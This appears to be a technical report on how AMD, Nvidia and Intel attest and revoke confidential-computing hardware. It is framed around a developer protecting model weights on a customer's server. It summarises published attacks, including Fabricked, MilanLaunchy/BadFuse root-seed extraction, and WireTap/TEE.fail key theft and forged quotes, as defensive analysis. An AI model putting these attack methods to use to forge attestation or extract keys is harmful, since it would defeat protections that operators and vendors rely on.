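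AMD designed the service to let operators fetch and store certificates for unreleased firmware, so that they can install an urgent update without waiting for a certificate. The specification is inconsistent on this point, because it also lists a request for a version above the latest one as an error. In 2019, Buhren and colleagues suggested that AMD stop certifying firmware with known flaws, but the service accepts requests for any version in the permitted range, including old ones. A valid certificate therefore confirms which versions a key belongs to, but not that those versions are still safe.

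AMD also publishes a revocation list for each processor line. The list follows the internet standard RFC 5280, under which each entry identifies a certificate by its serial number. The root and intermediate certificates have their own serial numbers, but every VCEK certificate has the serial number zero, so an entry for zero would match every chip in the line at every firmware version. AMD can therefore use the list to revoke its signing authorities, but not to revoke a single server or a flawed firmware version. Revoking a signing authority would invalidate attestation for the whole processor line. For Genoa, it would also invalidate attestation for the Siena line, which uses the same root and intermediate keys.

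Cloud providers can use the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) instead of the VCEK. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) defines the VLEK's seed as a value unique to one provider and one processor line, rather than to one chip. The provider requests the resulting chain of seeds from AMD and loads it into its servers, and the VCEK protects the transfer. Like the VCEK, the VLEK changes with the firmware version, and its certificates have the serial number zero. VLEK certificates name the provider instead of the chip and have their own intermediate key and revocation list.

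A thief who stole a VLEK seed could presumably pose as any of the provider's servers of that line. The developer would also depend on the provider for the certificate, because requesting it requires a secret that the provider holds, according to the documentation of Google's verification library on pkg.go.dev. In the running example the customer owns the server, so the developer would normally receive a report signed with a VCEK, but a customer who rents servers might present one signed with a VLEK.

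### Minimum versions from security bulletins

AMD announces fixes in security bulletins on its website. For each processor line, a bulletin usually lists the firmware package with the fix, the date AMD gave it to server makers, and the lowest version number that a relying party should accept. AMD labels the SEV firmware's version number TCB[SNP] and writes it in hexadecimal, so 0x18 means 24.

Google researchers found that AMD processors did not properly verify AMD's signature on microcode, so an attacker with administrator rights could load their own microcode and defeat the protection of a confidential VM. AMD gave server makers the fix for Milan on December 13, 2024, and the fix for Genoa on December 16. In bulletin AMD-SB-3019, published on February 3, 2025, AMD listed a TCB[SNP] of 24 for Milan and 23 for Genoa.

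To make the fix for the microcode flaw show in attestation, AMD updated the SEV firmware, so that firmware's version is the number to check. The operator had to install a new BIOS and restart the server before reports showed the fix. The new BIOS also mattered for later fixes, because a server with an older one would raise an error if the operating system tried to load newer microcode while the server was running.

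The first edition of the bulletin omitted Turin. AMD added it on April 7, 2025, listing a firmware version planned for release that month but no TCB[SNP] value. A developer who had raised the minimums in February therefore had to reread the bulletin in April, and still found no minimum value for Turin to put in the policy.

If the developer misses a bulletin, the verifier gives no warning. The AMD minimum is a number someone entered in a policy, and the broker will keep using it for years. Intel's collateral expires, so an unmaintained Intel verifier eventually stops accepting reports.

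The minimums rose again because of Fabricked, an attack on the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD processor (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, *Fabricked*, 2026). When a server starts, the Secure Processor sets up a table that records which VM owns each page of memory. The main processor uses this table to keep the hypervisor out of confidential VMs. Malicious software on the host can misdirect traffic on the fabric so that the Secure Processor finishes starting without setting up the protection correctly. The attacker can then read and change the VM's memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked* gives the success rate as 100%.

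AMD delivered the fixes to server makers between November 26 and December 15, 2025, and published *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), bulletin AMD-SB-3034, on April 14, 2026. Operators had about four months to update before the flaw became public, although the package for embedded Turin processors came out only the day before.

| Processor line | Minimum TCB[SNP] for the microcode flaw | Minimum TCB[SNP] for Fabricked |
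|---|---|---|
| Milan | 0x18 (24) | 0x1D (29), with mitigation bit 4 |
| Genoa | 0x17 (23) | 0x1C (28) |
| Turin | None listed | 0x5 (5) |

Each processor line numbers its firmware versions separately, so version 5 on Turin is not older than version 29 on Milan. The verifier must therefore identify the processor before it compares versions. Turin certificates also include a version number for a firmware component that Milan and Genoa certificates do not list.

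AMD gave Fabricked a severity score of 5.9 out of 10, counting a loss of integrity but not of confidentiality. But the researchers reported that they could read the victim's memory, which is what a model developer fears most. A developer who acted only on flaws with high scores would not have fixed this one.

Attacks through the fabric remained possible after the fix for Fabricked. *Mior* (2026) describes one in which the Secure Processor's start-up checks pass although critical memory protections are still missing. It belongs to a class of attacks that researchers at ETH Zurich call XCA. The attacker needs no physical access but must control the server's hypervisor and BIOS, as the customer does in the running example. He can then read and modify the VM's memory or forge valid attestation reports.

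The project page is dated September 4, 2026, but The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* reports that the attack became public in the week of November 13. By then AMD had listed new SEV firmware dated August 12, and it planned to give server makers the platform firmware in December. A server that has only the Fabricked fix lacks this newer firmware, so the developer will have to raise the minimum again. If the developer does so before server makers release their BIOS updates, customers will lose access and have no way to comply.

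Raising the minimum firmware version should work against both attacks. They mislead the Secure Processor at start-up but, as the researchers describe them, do not extract its root secret, so a report forged on a vulnerable server should still carry the old firmware's version number.

### Fixes that show only as a bit

AMD signals some fixes with single bits that accompany the version numbers, either instead of a version change or in addition to one. The meaning of a bit can depend on both the processor and the flaw. For Fabricked on Milan, the bulletin lists mitigation bit 4 in addition to the minimum version. A verifier that compares only versions may accept a server on which the fix is not fully in effect.

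AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (bulletin AMD-SB-3033, August 11, 2026) covers a flaw that could let an attacker run their own code on the Secure Processor. The bulletin lists no minimum version, but a relying party can recognise the fix by bit 5 of the platform information. AMD adds that the fixed package for Milan did not change the bootloader's version number.

A bit in the report that marks an update as installed is weaker evidence than a version number. The hash chain prevents firmware at version 28 from signing as version 29, but nothing comparable protects the bit, which the firmware writes into the report. If the version number stays the same, so does the key. An attacker who runs his own code on an unpatched Secure Processor could therefore set the bit and sign the report with the same key the patched firmware would use. A cooperative operator can use the bit to show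 that he has installed the update, but a verifier can't use it to detect an operator who has already exploited the flaw.

AMD considers the bit sufficient because this attack requires physical access, which SEV-SNP does not claim to resist, and it describes the fix as an additional precaution. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) uses the same argument to rule out any fix for memory interposers. The argument is less reassuring when the server is in the customer's own building and the customer is the suspected thief.

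AMD has also withdrawn attestation values after publishing them. In a bulletin on EPYC server processors, AMD (2026) described two flaws related to Fabricked. One of them, with a severity score of 8.5, could let an administrator run code on the Secure Processor. AMD published the bulletin on May 12, 2026, the day the embargo ended for XCA's *BreakFAST*, another attack through the fabric. On September 24, AMD removed the mitigation bits and TCB values from the bulletin without explanation, so the developer now has no listed value to enforce for these flaws. The fixes came in the same packages as the Fabricked fix, so a server that meets the Fabricked requirements probably has them, but AMD does not confirm this in the bulletin.

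### From old firmware to the root secret

Buhren and colleagues had already shown in 2021 that someone with physical access could defeat the hash chain. They disturbed the processor's supply voltage during start-up, which let them run their own code on the Secure Processors of Naples, Rome and Milan chips. The equipment cost about $42, and they prepared a Milan server in less than four hours. The seeds they extracted from the Milan chip let them compute its VCEK for every possible combination of firmware versions. An attacker could do this to their own chip in a laboratory and later use the key to attack remote systems.

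The attack exposed a weakness in deriving the VCEK from the version number in the firmware's header rather than from the firmware's contents. The researchers labelled their own firmware as version 255, and the boot ROM supplied the matching seeds. They proposed deriving the key from a hash of the firmware, as in the existing DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) scheme. Malicious firmware would then receive a key that matched no AMD certificate. But every update, even one without a security fix, would change the key, and new firmware could no longer sign as an older version.

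Shen and Qin achieved the same result without physical access. Their attacker has administrator control of the host and can remotely replace the firmware in the server's flash memory through the baseboard management controller, a small computer for managing servers. SEV-SNP is meant to withstand this attacker, since its threat model treats both the hypervisor and the BIOS as potentially malicious.

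The first of the attack's two parts, MilanLaunchy, lets the attacker run his own code on the Secure Processor. It exploits a flaw in how Milan handles encrypted firmware, which AMD had disclosed in 2021 without technical details. AMD cannot change the boot ROM of existing chips, and Milan allows old bootloaders to be installed, so an attacker can always bring the flaw back. To address the flaw, AMD stopped distributing encrypted firmware and raised the bootloader's version number, starting with the firmware package MilanPI 1.0.0.3.

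This remedy works if the attacker uses only MilanLaunchy. The attack runs at the lowest bootloader version, so it reveals only that version's seeds. A relying party that requires a newer bootloader will reject the attacker's reports, as AMD intended when it introduced the VCEK.

BadFuse, the second part, removes this protection. AMD had prevented firmware from reading the secret fuses but not from writing to them. Shen and Qin found two independent ways to exploit this gap, either of which yields the chip's root VCEK seed. In the short chain above, the attacker gets 41 from MilanLaunchy and 37 from BadFuse.

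The attacker needs the old firmware only once, to extract the root seed. The chains for the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the microcode all start from that seed, so raising the minimum version of any of them no longer helps.

The mitigation bits would not expose him either, since he writes the whole report himself. If AMD announced a new minimum firmware version the next day, he could immediately compute the matching key and download its certificate from AMD's service. The seed belongs to a single chip, but a customer who owns that chip does not need the seed of any other.

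Most of the mitigations Shen and Qin propose are for future chips. AMD could remove an undocumented feature that lets a processor accept firmware signed with a key other than AMD's, or make the VCEK depend on which key signed the firmware. It could also derive the VCEK from the firmware's contents, though this has the drawbacks already known from the 2021 proposal. The hardware could block any change to the VCEK fuses after manufacture. AMD could also enforce the error checks it designed for these fuses but left switched off, which would limit how much an attacker could alter undetected.

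Genoa and Turin also check the firmware after decrypting it, which rules out MilanLaunchy. Shen and Qin demonstrated BadFuse only on Milan, so it is unclear whether the later processors have the same gap in their fuse protection. To exploit such a gap, an attacker would need another way to run code on their Secure Processors.

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on January 6, 2026. AMD first set publication for February 24, then asked to delay it until May 12 because the flaw also affects some Threadripper PRO workstation processors. Those chips have no VCEK that could reveal old firmware to a remote party. The researchers reported BadFuse on April 8. On April 29, AMD answered that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary on this ticket", because BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which uses a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed.

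The dependency is real, but AMD's answer has the same weakness as Intel's answer about the Celeron, because it overlooks an owner who runs old firmware on purpose. Before BadFuse, the version number would have revealed that such an owner's firmware was old.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (May 12, 2026) calls MilanLaunchy a legacy attack that is not possible on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards. This is correct for a server running that firmware, but it does not cover one whose owner has rolled back to an earlier version. The brief does not mention BadFuse.

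AMD's bulletin of August 11 also thanks Shen, but it seems to concern a different problem. It describes an attack that requires physical access and also affects Genoa and Turin, and it refers to firmware that AMD released in November and December 2025, before AMD had received either report. Neither statement describes a way to recover Milan chips whose root seed an attacker may have taken, and no firmware update could do so. A developer who finds the risk too great can refuse all attestation reports from Milan processors. AMD's certificates identify the processor line, and an attacker with a Milan chip's seed cannot use it to pose as a Genoa or Turin chip.

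## How Nvidia checks and revokes GPU certificates and firmware records

For each version of its driver and GPU firmware, Nvidia publishes a reference integrity manifest (RIM), a signed record of the measurements that the version should produce. A verifier looks up the manifests for the versions that a GPU reports. Nvidia has no ranked list of firmware levels like Intel's TCB Info, so old firmware passes if it matches its own manifest. Nvidia retires a version by revoking the certificate behind its manifest, and a single GPU by revoking that GPU's certificate.

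In the running example, the customer installs the VBIOS, the GPU's boot firmware, on the card. The driver runs inside the confidential VM and loads additional firmware, bundled with the driver, onto the GPU. The developer builds the VM image and therefore chooses the driver version, but depends on the customer for the VBIOS.

### From the nonce to the comparison

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning systems conference MLSys, Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed the process by intercepting traffic between Nvidia's software and an H100, a Hopper-generation GPU. They report that the verifier runs inside the confidential VM, though a remote service can make the same checks.

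The verifier first collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the lowest two, the Attestation Certificate and the Device Identity Certificate, and the driver supplies the three above them. A compromised driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier uses a copy it already holds instead. It checks the signatures from the Device Identity Certificate up to the root and queries Nvidia's OCSP service to find out whether Nvidia has revoked any of these certificates.

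If the chain passes, the verifier requests the attestation report. The GPU signs the report with its attestation key and includes the verifier's nonce. The report has 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component, such as firmware or a configuration. A separate block in the report identifies the driver and the VBIOS.

The verifier uses these identifiers to download one manifest for the driver and one for the VBIOS. Each manifest has its own signature and certificate chain, so the verifier needs a second stored root certificate and another round of OCSP requests. It then compares the GPU's records with the manifests, and verification fails if both manifests cover the same record. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

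According to the IETF's description of the RIM service, anyone can list the manifests and download any of them, such as the one for driver 535.104.05 on the H100's chip. A listed manifest may still have a revoked certificate, which only the OCSP check reveals.

According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a verifier's results include the outcome of each check, the reason for any revocation, the driver and VBIOS versions, and whether the GPU's debugging facilities are on. The results do not establish which server holds the GPU. The TEE.fail researchers exploited this gap by reusing attestation from a GPU in another machine.

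### A key that depends on the firmware's contents

Like Intel's and AMD's processors, Nvidia's GPUs get a new attestation key when certain parts of their firmware change, according to Gu and colleagues. Nvidia discloses little about which parts trigger a new key.

Each GPU has a permanent Device Identity Key in its fuses. At start-up, the GPU derives a separate attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of specific firmware, and the identity key signs the certificate for it. After a firmware update, the GPU can therefore certify its new attestation key itself, whereas operators of Intel and AMD machines need to fetch a certificate from the vendor.

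The method resembles DICE, the scheme that Buhren and colleagues recommended to AMD, so a false version number would not be enough to get the genuine version's key. But this protection covers only the firmware that the GPU measures for this purpose. The attestation certificate includes a firmware ID, which the verifier checks against the one in the attestation report. For BlueField-3, an Nvidia network processor, Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that one ID is a hash of the hardware configuration and the first piece of changeable firmware, while a second ID covers the firmware that runs later. Nvidia does not say in its GPU documentation what the GPU's ID covers. If it covers only the first piece, a fix to later firmware would leave the attestation key unchanged. An attacker who had stolen the key through the old flaw could then sign reports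 for the fixed version.

It would be worse if an attacker stole the Device Identity Key, because they could certify any attestation key with any firmware ID. A firmware update would not stop them, so Nvidia would have to revoke the GPU's certificate. Gu and colleagues infer from Nvidia's patents that only SEC2, a security processor inside the GPU, can read this key.

### Nvidia's remote service and the local verifier

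Nvidia's *Introduction* to its Remote Attestation Service describes a cloud service that takes a GPU's evidence and returns a signed token with the result. The service fetches the manifests, queries the OCSP service and compares the measurements, according to Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues at Intel and Nvidia. Nvidia runs it in an attested enclave to make it harder for outsiders to tamper with the verification. The service also collects the caller's IP address and the GPU's unique identity, so Nvidia learns which GPUs are in use for confidential computing.

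A developer may rely on Nvidia's attestation service without having chosen it. In the setup that Nvidia documents, the key broker Trustee sends GPU evidence there by default. Intel's Trust Authority, a separate attestation service, also forwards GPU evidence to Nvidia and copies the results into a token that Intel signs.

With a local verifier, the developer makes the comparison. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* explains that the software still uses Nvidia's RIM and OCSP services. Nvidia therefore continues to decide which GPUs and versions are valid. According to Nvidia's *Usage* guide, the user can supply manifests from local files, a different root certificate, or other addresses for the two services. Nvidia's *Introduction* to this older verifier discourages running it on its own in production and recommends Nvidia's attestation software kit instead.

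The command-line tool built on that kit verifies locally unless the user asks for the remote service, and it accepts a policy file from the relying party. The sample policy in Nvidia's *Introduction* to the tool requires secure boot to be on and debugging to be off, but sets no minimum version. A developer who copied it would accept an outdated driver or VBIOS as long as its manifest was still valid. The results include both version numbers, so the developer can add a minimum but has to choose it.

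### Revoking one GPU or a whole version

The OCSP service has covered both kinds of certificate since it launched in July 2023, according to Nvidia's *Releases* page. In August 2024, Nvidia extended it to NVSwitches, the chips that connect the GPUs in a large server. The switches have their own device certificates and manifests, so a developer whose model needs several GPUs may have to check them too.

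If Nvidia revokes a certificate in the GPU's own chain, its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the operator stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement. An operator can recover from a revoked manifest certificate only by switching to a driver or VBIOS version that Nvidia has not revoked.

| What Nvidia revokes | What stops passing | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
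| One GPU's identity certificate | That GPU, with any firmware | Replace the GPU |
| A certificate higher in the device chain | Presumably every GPU below it | Replace the GPUs |
| The certificate behind a driver's manifest | Every GPU running with that driver | Install another driver |
| The certificate behind a VBIOS manifest | Every GPU with that VBIOS | Install another VBIOS |

Nvidia can thus revoke a single GPU, whereas AMD's revocation list cannot single out one server. But Nvidia has no intermediate status for firmware that is outdated but still acceptable. Revoking a popular driver's manifest certificate would stop attestation for all its users, unless Nvidia gave them time to update first. Nvidia therefore has reason to revoke a version only when the flaw is serious, and the developer has reason to set a stricter minimum version.

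Whether Nvidia can retire one version without affecting others also depends on how many manifests share a signing certificate. For ConnectX-7, an Nvidia network card, the IETF's description suggests that the signer of the product's manifests has a single certificate, valid until the end of 2039. If Nvidia revoked it, every firmware version of the card would be rejected at once. For GPUs, Nvidia's guidance describes revocation as affecting an individual driver or VBIOS, which suggests that different versions have different certificates.

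The remote service returns an error for a certificate whose status is "revoked" or "unknown". Expiry has similar consequences. A separate *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, which covers problems common to all of Nvidia's verifiers, advises a newer version if a manifest's certificate has expired and a replacement if the device's own certificate has expired.

### CERTHOLD

Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the supported combinations of GPU, VBIOS, driver and confidential-computing mode. One possible entry in its manifest status column is CERTHOLD. The name comes from "certificate hold", a standard reason for revoking a certificate, and an issuer can later lift the hold.

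Nvidia puts a manifest certificate on hold to mark the driver or firmware as an early-access version, according to *Evidence Policy*, its reference page for the verifier's settings. The hold does not mean that Nvidia has found a flaw.

Nvidia's remote service accepted versions on hold until release 3.3 on December 5, 2024, according to the service's *Releases* page. Since then, it has rejected them unless the client adds a particular header to its request. A developer testing a pre-release driver could therefore have lost attestation that day without changing anything. The local tools also reject versions on hold by default but have an option to accept them.

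The relying party can override a hold, but the documented policy settings offer no similar exception for a certificate that Nvidia has revoked for another reason. A verifier that accepts a hold adds a warning to the results. A broker that receives a finished token should check for this warning, because whoever requested the token may have chosen to accept holds.

The option applies to every hold, so it also accepts pre-release versions that the developer has never tested. Nvidia does not document using holds to suspend released drivers, but if it ever did so while investigating a flaw, brokers with the option on would keep releasing keys. A developer who needs one early driver can reduce the risk by also listing the exact versions that the broker may accept.

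### Rollback limits

Nvidia's HGX Hopper platform is a server board with several Hopper GPUs. Once an operator uses confidential computing on it with firmware 1.8.0 or later, Nvidia does not support going back to 1.7.1 or earlier.

"Not supported" may mean that the hardware blocks the older firmware, or only that Nvidia won't help anyone who installs it. The attack on AMD's Milan processors began with an owner reinstalling old, flawed firmware to steal a secret. If the GPU enforces the limit, the customer in the example cannot do the same with firmware from before 1.8.0. Otherwise, the developer has to rely on the attestation report to reveal the old VBIOS, which works only as long as the old firmware does not expose the GPU's identity key.

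Firmware 1.8.0 is also the minimum for H100 and H200 GPUs in the 580TRD1 release of Nvidia's confidential-computing software, in the mode that gives each confidential VM one GPU. Nvidia lists the matching VBIOS as 96.00.D9.00.XX (D9 is hexadecimal). The minimum for the H800, another Hopper GPU, is much lower, at 96.00.5E.00.02, so a developer's policy has to check the GPU model before comparing VBIOS versions. These minimums are requirements for using the release, and an older VBIOS may still pass attestation if its manifest remains valid.

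### Stored answers and air-gapped sites

OCSP responses expire. The sample response in Nvidia's *API Documentation* was produced on September 11, 2024, and was valid for exactly 24 hours. Nvidia may use other periods for other certificates.

By default, the verifier sends a nonce with each OCSP request, separate from the one in the attestation report, and rejects any response that does not contain it. A revocation therefore takes effect at the next check. Operators who attest many GPUs can switch this nonce off and reuse responses. If a response is valid for 24 hours, a GPU could then pass for up to a day after Nvidia revokes it, which is still much shorter than the 30 days for which Intel's collateral remains valid. An attacker on the network could also replay an old "good" response. Nvidia recommends an encrypted connection in this case, but describes it as only a partial remedy.

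The remote service may also store data. In its notes for release 3.5.1, dated February 6, 2025, Nvidia mentions fixes for "regular cache invalidation", or discarding stored data, but doesn't explain which data the service had kept too long. Developers who use the remote service can't control this caching.

An air-gapped site, which has no connection to outside networks, can't query the OCSP service. It can download the manifests in advance and keep the root certificates on site. A verifier can then confirm that a genuine GPU signed the report, that the nonce is correct, and that the measurements match the manifests. But it can't learn whether Nvidia has revoked the GPU or the driver version since the last download. The older local verifier has options to drop the OCSP nonce and to accept a certificate on hold, but its usage guide lists no option to skip the revocation check.

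Nvidia's Trust Outpost stores manifests and OCSP data on the customer's premises. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* page recommends it for air-gapped systems, but access requires an agreement with Nvidia. Its data can be no newer than the last transfer from outside, and a stored OCSP response can't contain a nonce the verifier has just generated. If the customer runs the store, the developer also needs a way to detect when the customer stops updating it.

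The operator could also use Nvidia's command-line tool to save the evidence to a file and carry it out to a verifier with a network connection, which can check it against current revocation data. The developer would first have to send in a nonce the same way. This might work for a key that the customer needs once a month, but hardly for a server that has to restart at night. The developer would have to decide which of these arrangements to accept for disconnected customers.

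For the ConnectX-7 network card, the manifest signer's certificate also contains the address of a downloadable revocation list. A site could import such a list as a single file and check many certificates against it. Nvidia's GPU attestation guides describe only the OCSP service.

### Closed components

Nvidia does not publish its GPU firmware, so Gu and colleagues had to infer much of its behaviour. Even the division of work among the GPU's security processors is unclear. A 2023 talk at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference, assigned attestation to the Foundation Security Processor, while Nvidia's patents assign it to SEC2. The researchers consider the difference unimportant for security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. But it could matter if a flaw lets an attacker run code on one of them, because developers could not tell whether the attacker could also have reached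 the attestation key.

The study also measured how much of the GPU's configuration the host can still read in confidential mode, when a firewall hides most of the control registers. These registers are small storage locations through which a host configures the chip. The researchers read the entire 16 MB register space four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. Of these, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. Nvidia does not publicly document what each register does, and the researchers asked it to explain why these remain readable.

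The traffic between the confidential VM and the GPU also leaks information. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands but not the bookkeeping data around them, so a malicious host can watch the progress of commands and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them. It is still unknown how CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on GPUs, protects model weights on their way to the GPU. The relevant parts are closed-source, so researchers could only reason about what CUDA should do.

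None of these findings exposed weights or an attestation key, and the researchers reported them all to Nvidia. They tested VBIOS 96.00.61.00.01, which is older than the minimum version for H100s in the 580TRD1 release, so Nvidia may have fixed some of the problems since.

### Changes to what passes attestation

AMD's security bulletins often give the minimum version that a verifier should require. Nvidia's bulletins from 2025 and 2026 do not appear to do so. After one driver bulletin, an operator of air-gapped servers for a financial-sector customer asked on Nvidia's forum whether servers with no outside connection had to be patched, and which driver version would be enough (*NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*). A developer setting a minimum version also has to decide which driver is enough, because the manifest for an unpatched driver stays valid until Nvidia revokes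 its certificate.

In the nearest known case, genuine GPUs can fail attestation after a hardware repair. On some Hopper GPUs, Nvidia permanently switches off faulty memory channels by programming fuses, so that customers do not have to return the GPU. This changes the GPU's measurements, and drivers before r550.127.05 do not recognise the change as legitimate, which can cause a measurement mismatch. Nvidia stresses that this is not a vulnerability and recommends the newer driver.

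Until the update, the developer cannot tell from the mismatch alone whether a GPU has been repaired or altered. Nvidia suggests that operators point their security teams to the advisory to confirm that the failure has a harmless cause. That may satisfy an operator that trusts its own staff and hardware, but a customer trying to steal the weights could cite the same advisory. The developer can instead rebuild the VM image with the newer driver and withhold the key from any GPU that still fails.

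## Revoking one machine's key after it has been stolen

A stolen signing key needs a narrower fix than flawed firmware because the vendor has to stop trusting one machine, whose firmware may be sound, without affecting others of the same model. AMD's revocation list cannot single out a server. Nvidia can revoke one GPU by changing its OCSP service's response. Intel publishes lists of revoked Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) certificates, which verifiers download and search themselves. Two attacks from October 2025, WireTap and TEE.fail, showed how cheaply someone can steal the keys these lists are meant to revoke.

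### What an entry in Intel's list covers

Intel has two intermediate certificate authorities for PCKs. The Platform CA issues certificates for servers with several processors, and the Processor CA issues them for machines with one. Each signs a revocation list for its own certificates. Intel's root authority signs a third list, which can revoke either intermediate authority or the certificate used to verify TCB Info. To check a quote, a verifier needs the root list and the list from the intermediate authority that issued the machine's PCK certificate.

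Each entry in the revocation list identifies one certificate by its serial number, and a machine has a separate PCK certificate for each TCB level. Suppose the customer's server has certificates for three levels, and Intel revokes only the one that came with a forged quote. A thief who still has the server can install firmware from another level, steal the PCK for that level, and keep forging quotes with a certificate that hasn't been revoked. To shut the machine out, Intel has to revoke every certificate it has issued for that machine. Intel can find them through the Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), a number in every PCK certificate that stays the same when the firmware changes.

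Each list has an issue date, a date for the next update and a running number. Intel's specification sets no interval between updates, so a verifier must rely on the dates in the list it holds. The verifier can use the running number to refuse a list older than one it has already used, which an attacker might supply. Under RFC 5280, an entry has to stay on the list until the certificate has expired, which can take seven years for a PCK certificate.

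Revoking a PCK certificate disables every attestation key the PCK has signed, whether a quoting enclave or a thief created it, because a verifier can trace those keys back to Intel only through that certificate. SGX and TDX quotes both depend on the PCK, so both fail, including the owner's honest quotes.

### WireTap and TEE.fail

Both attacks require physical access to a server and control of its software. The attacker places an interposer between the processor and its memory. In these two attacks the interposer was passive, meaning that it recorded encrypted data without changing it. That was enough to steal a key, because the processor always encrypts the same value at the same address to the same ciphertext. An observer can recognise the repeats and use them to work out which values a program is using.

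According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built their interposer from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000. Within 45 minutes, they extracted the SGX attestation key from a server that had a fully trusted status and used DDR4, an older type of memory. They used the key to forge quotes and decrypt contract data on Phala and Secret, two networks that run private blockchain contracts in SGX. They also showed that a storage provider on a third network, Crust, could fake proof that it was storing customers' files.

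*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extended the attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. An earlier estimate for this kind of set-up was about $170,000. Intel's announcement, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), lists 4th- and 5th-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 as affected, so the attack applies to the TDX servers that a customer in the running example would buy.

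This time, Chuang and colleagues extracted the PCK itself, from a machine whose status was UpToDate, by observing a single signing operation. An attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign quotes as one quoting enclave, but an attacker with the PCK can create new attestation keys and certify them without running any Intel program. The researchers could then sign any SGX or TDX report, on any processor.

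Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that an interposer can reach Intel's keys because the enclaves that use them run in main memory. AMD's Secure Processor signs reports itself, and Chuang and colleagues did not report stealing a VCEK. They did extract other signing keys from a confidential VM on AMD's Zen 5 processors. Those processors hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor to prevent this kind of analysis, but someone watching the memory bus can still see the encrypted data.

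The researchers also got past Nvidia's attestation, without a stolen Nvidia key, because a GPU report does not identify the server that holds the GPU. In the running example, the developer relies on software in the confidential VM to collect the report from the attached GPU, and on the TDX quote to prove that this software is running. A thief who can forge the quote can run any program instead, including one that passes the broker's nonce to a genuine GPU in another computer and returns the resulting report as its own.

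Chuang and colleagues presented another computer's Nvidia attestation as theirs and ran GPU workloads without any TEE protection. They did this with a tool for hosting Jupyter notebooks and a front end for a large language model, both built on dstack, Phala's software kit for TDX. Nvidia could do little about this by revoking keys, because the GPU was genuine and its key was safe. Only Intel could disable the key used to forge the quote.

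Some thefts with the same equipment involve no forged report. On the Secret network, all validators share one master key. The researchers read a node's private key out of its SGX enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without stealing the PCK. In the running example, a customer could let the developer's VM start properly and receive the decryption key legitimately, then read the key from the memory bus. Every report in that exchange is true, so Intel has no forgery to discover.

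### The TEE.fail bot

As a demonstration, the researchers built a bot that produced forged attestations under the genuine Intel key they had stolen, and supplied a sample tool for verifying them. Intel responded on its community forum by asking everyone who verifies SGX or TDX quotes to make sure their PCK revocation list dated from after 2 p.m. Pacific time on November 9, 2025. Intel wrote that quotes from the bot should fail verification with the new list. Intel and AMD had published their responses to TEE.fail twelve days earlier, on October 28.

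The new list did not update the copies that verifiers already held. The bot's sample tool worked correctly but came with a stored copy of the old list, and Intel warned that anyone who used the tool would still see the forged quotes pass.

A developer's verifier could have made the same mistake in production. If it had downloaded the list on the morning of November 9 and kept it for the full 30 days Intel allows for its collateral, it could have accepted the bot's quotes until about December 9. Two developers with identical policies could have reached opposite conclusions about the same quote, depending on when each last downloaded the list.

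All the addresses in Intel's notice point to the Platform CA's list, in three versions of Intel's service, so a developer who refreshed only the Processor CA's list would have missed the change. Developers who did not read the forum relied on their verification software to download the list, on a schedule they might never have checked.

### Thefts that nobody reports

Intel had to identify the bot's key before revoking it. The bot's forged quotes made this easy. An Intel quote normally comes with its PCK certificate, so each forgery would have included the details of the certificate to revoke.

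A thief who wants a model's weights has no reason to be so open. He needs only one forged quote for one broker. Intel doesn't see the quote if the developer's verifier uses stored collateral, and the developer sees it but finds nothing wrong. Someone at the server might notice the interposer, especially one that has to slow the memory down, as TEE.fail's does, but in the running example the person at the server works for the thief.

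A broker could watch for one machine's PPID appearing on two different networks, which might happen if a thief copied the PCK of somebody else's server. This would catch a careless thief, but a more careful one could use the key of a machine he owns, which nobody else is using, or wait until the real server has gone out of service.

Before a key can be revoked, Sakurai observes, somebody has to report the compromise to the vendor, which may then take time to act. Intel invites such reports through its product security team, but did not say in its notice what evidence it needs or how quickly it responds. It presumably needs some evidence, since otherwise someone could disable a competitor's server with a false report. For the Milan processors whose root secrets Shen and Qin extracted, even a well-documented report could not lead to an entry on AMD's list.

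A PCK certificate's absence from the list is therefore little indication that the key hasn't been stolen. Checking the list is still worthwhile, because it takes almost no effort and lets a developer reject keys that were revoked after someone else discovered the theft. But a developer who worries that a particular customer has stolen a key can't treat a clean result as evidence that the customer is honest.

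### The dispute over physical attacks

Intel and AMD do not regard the interposer attacks as flaws in their products. Intel wrote that TEE.fail did not change its position that such attacks are out of scope, and it had said much the same about WireTap. AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail. It gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its bulletin on work by the group behind Battering RAM, another interposer attack.

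Because of this position, a server vulnerable to TEE.fail keeps its UpToDate status. Intel has no corrected firmware to require through a TCB recovery. But it did revoke the bot's key, which suggests that it will revoke a stolen key even if it accepts no responsibility for the theft.

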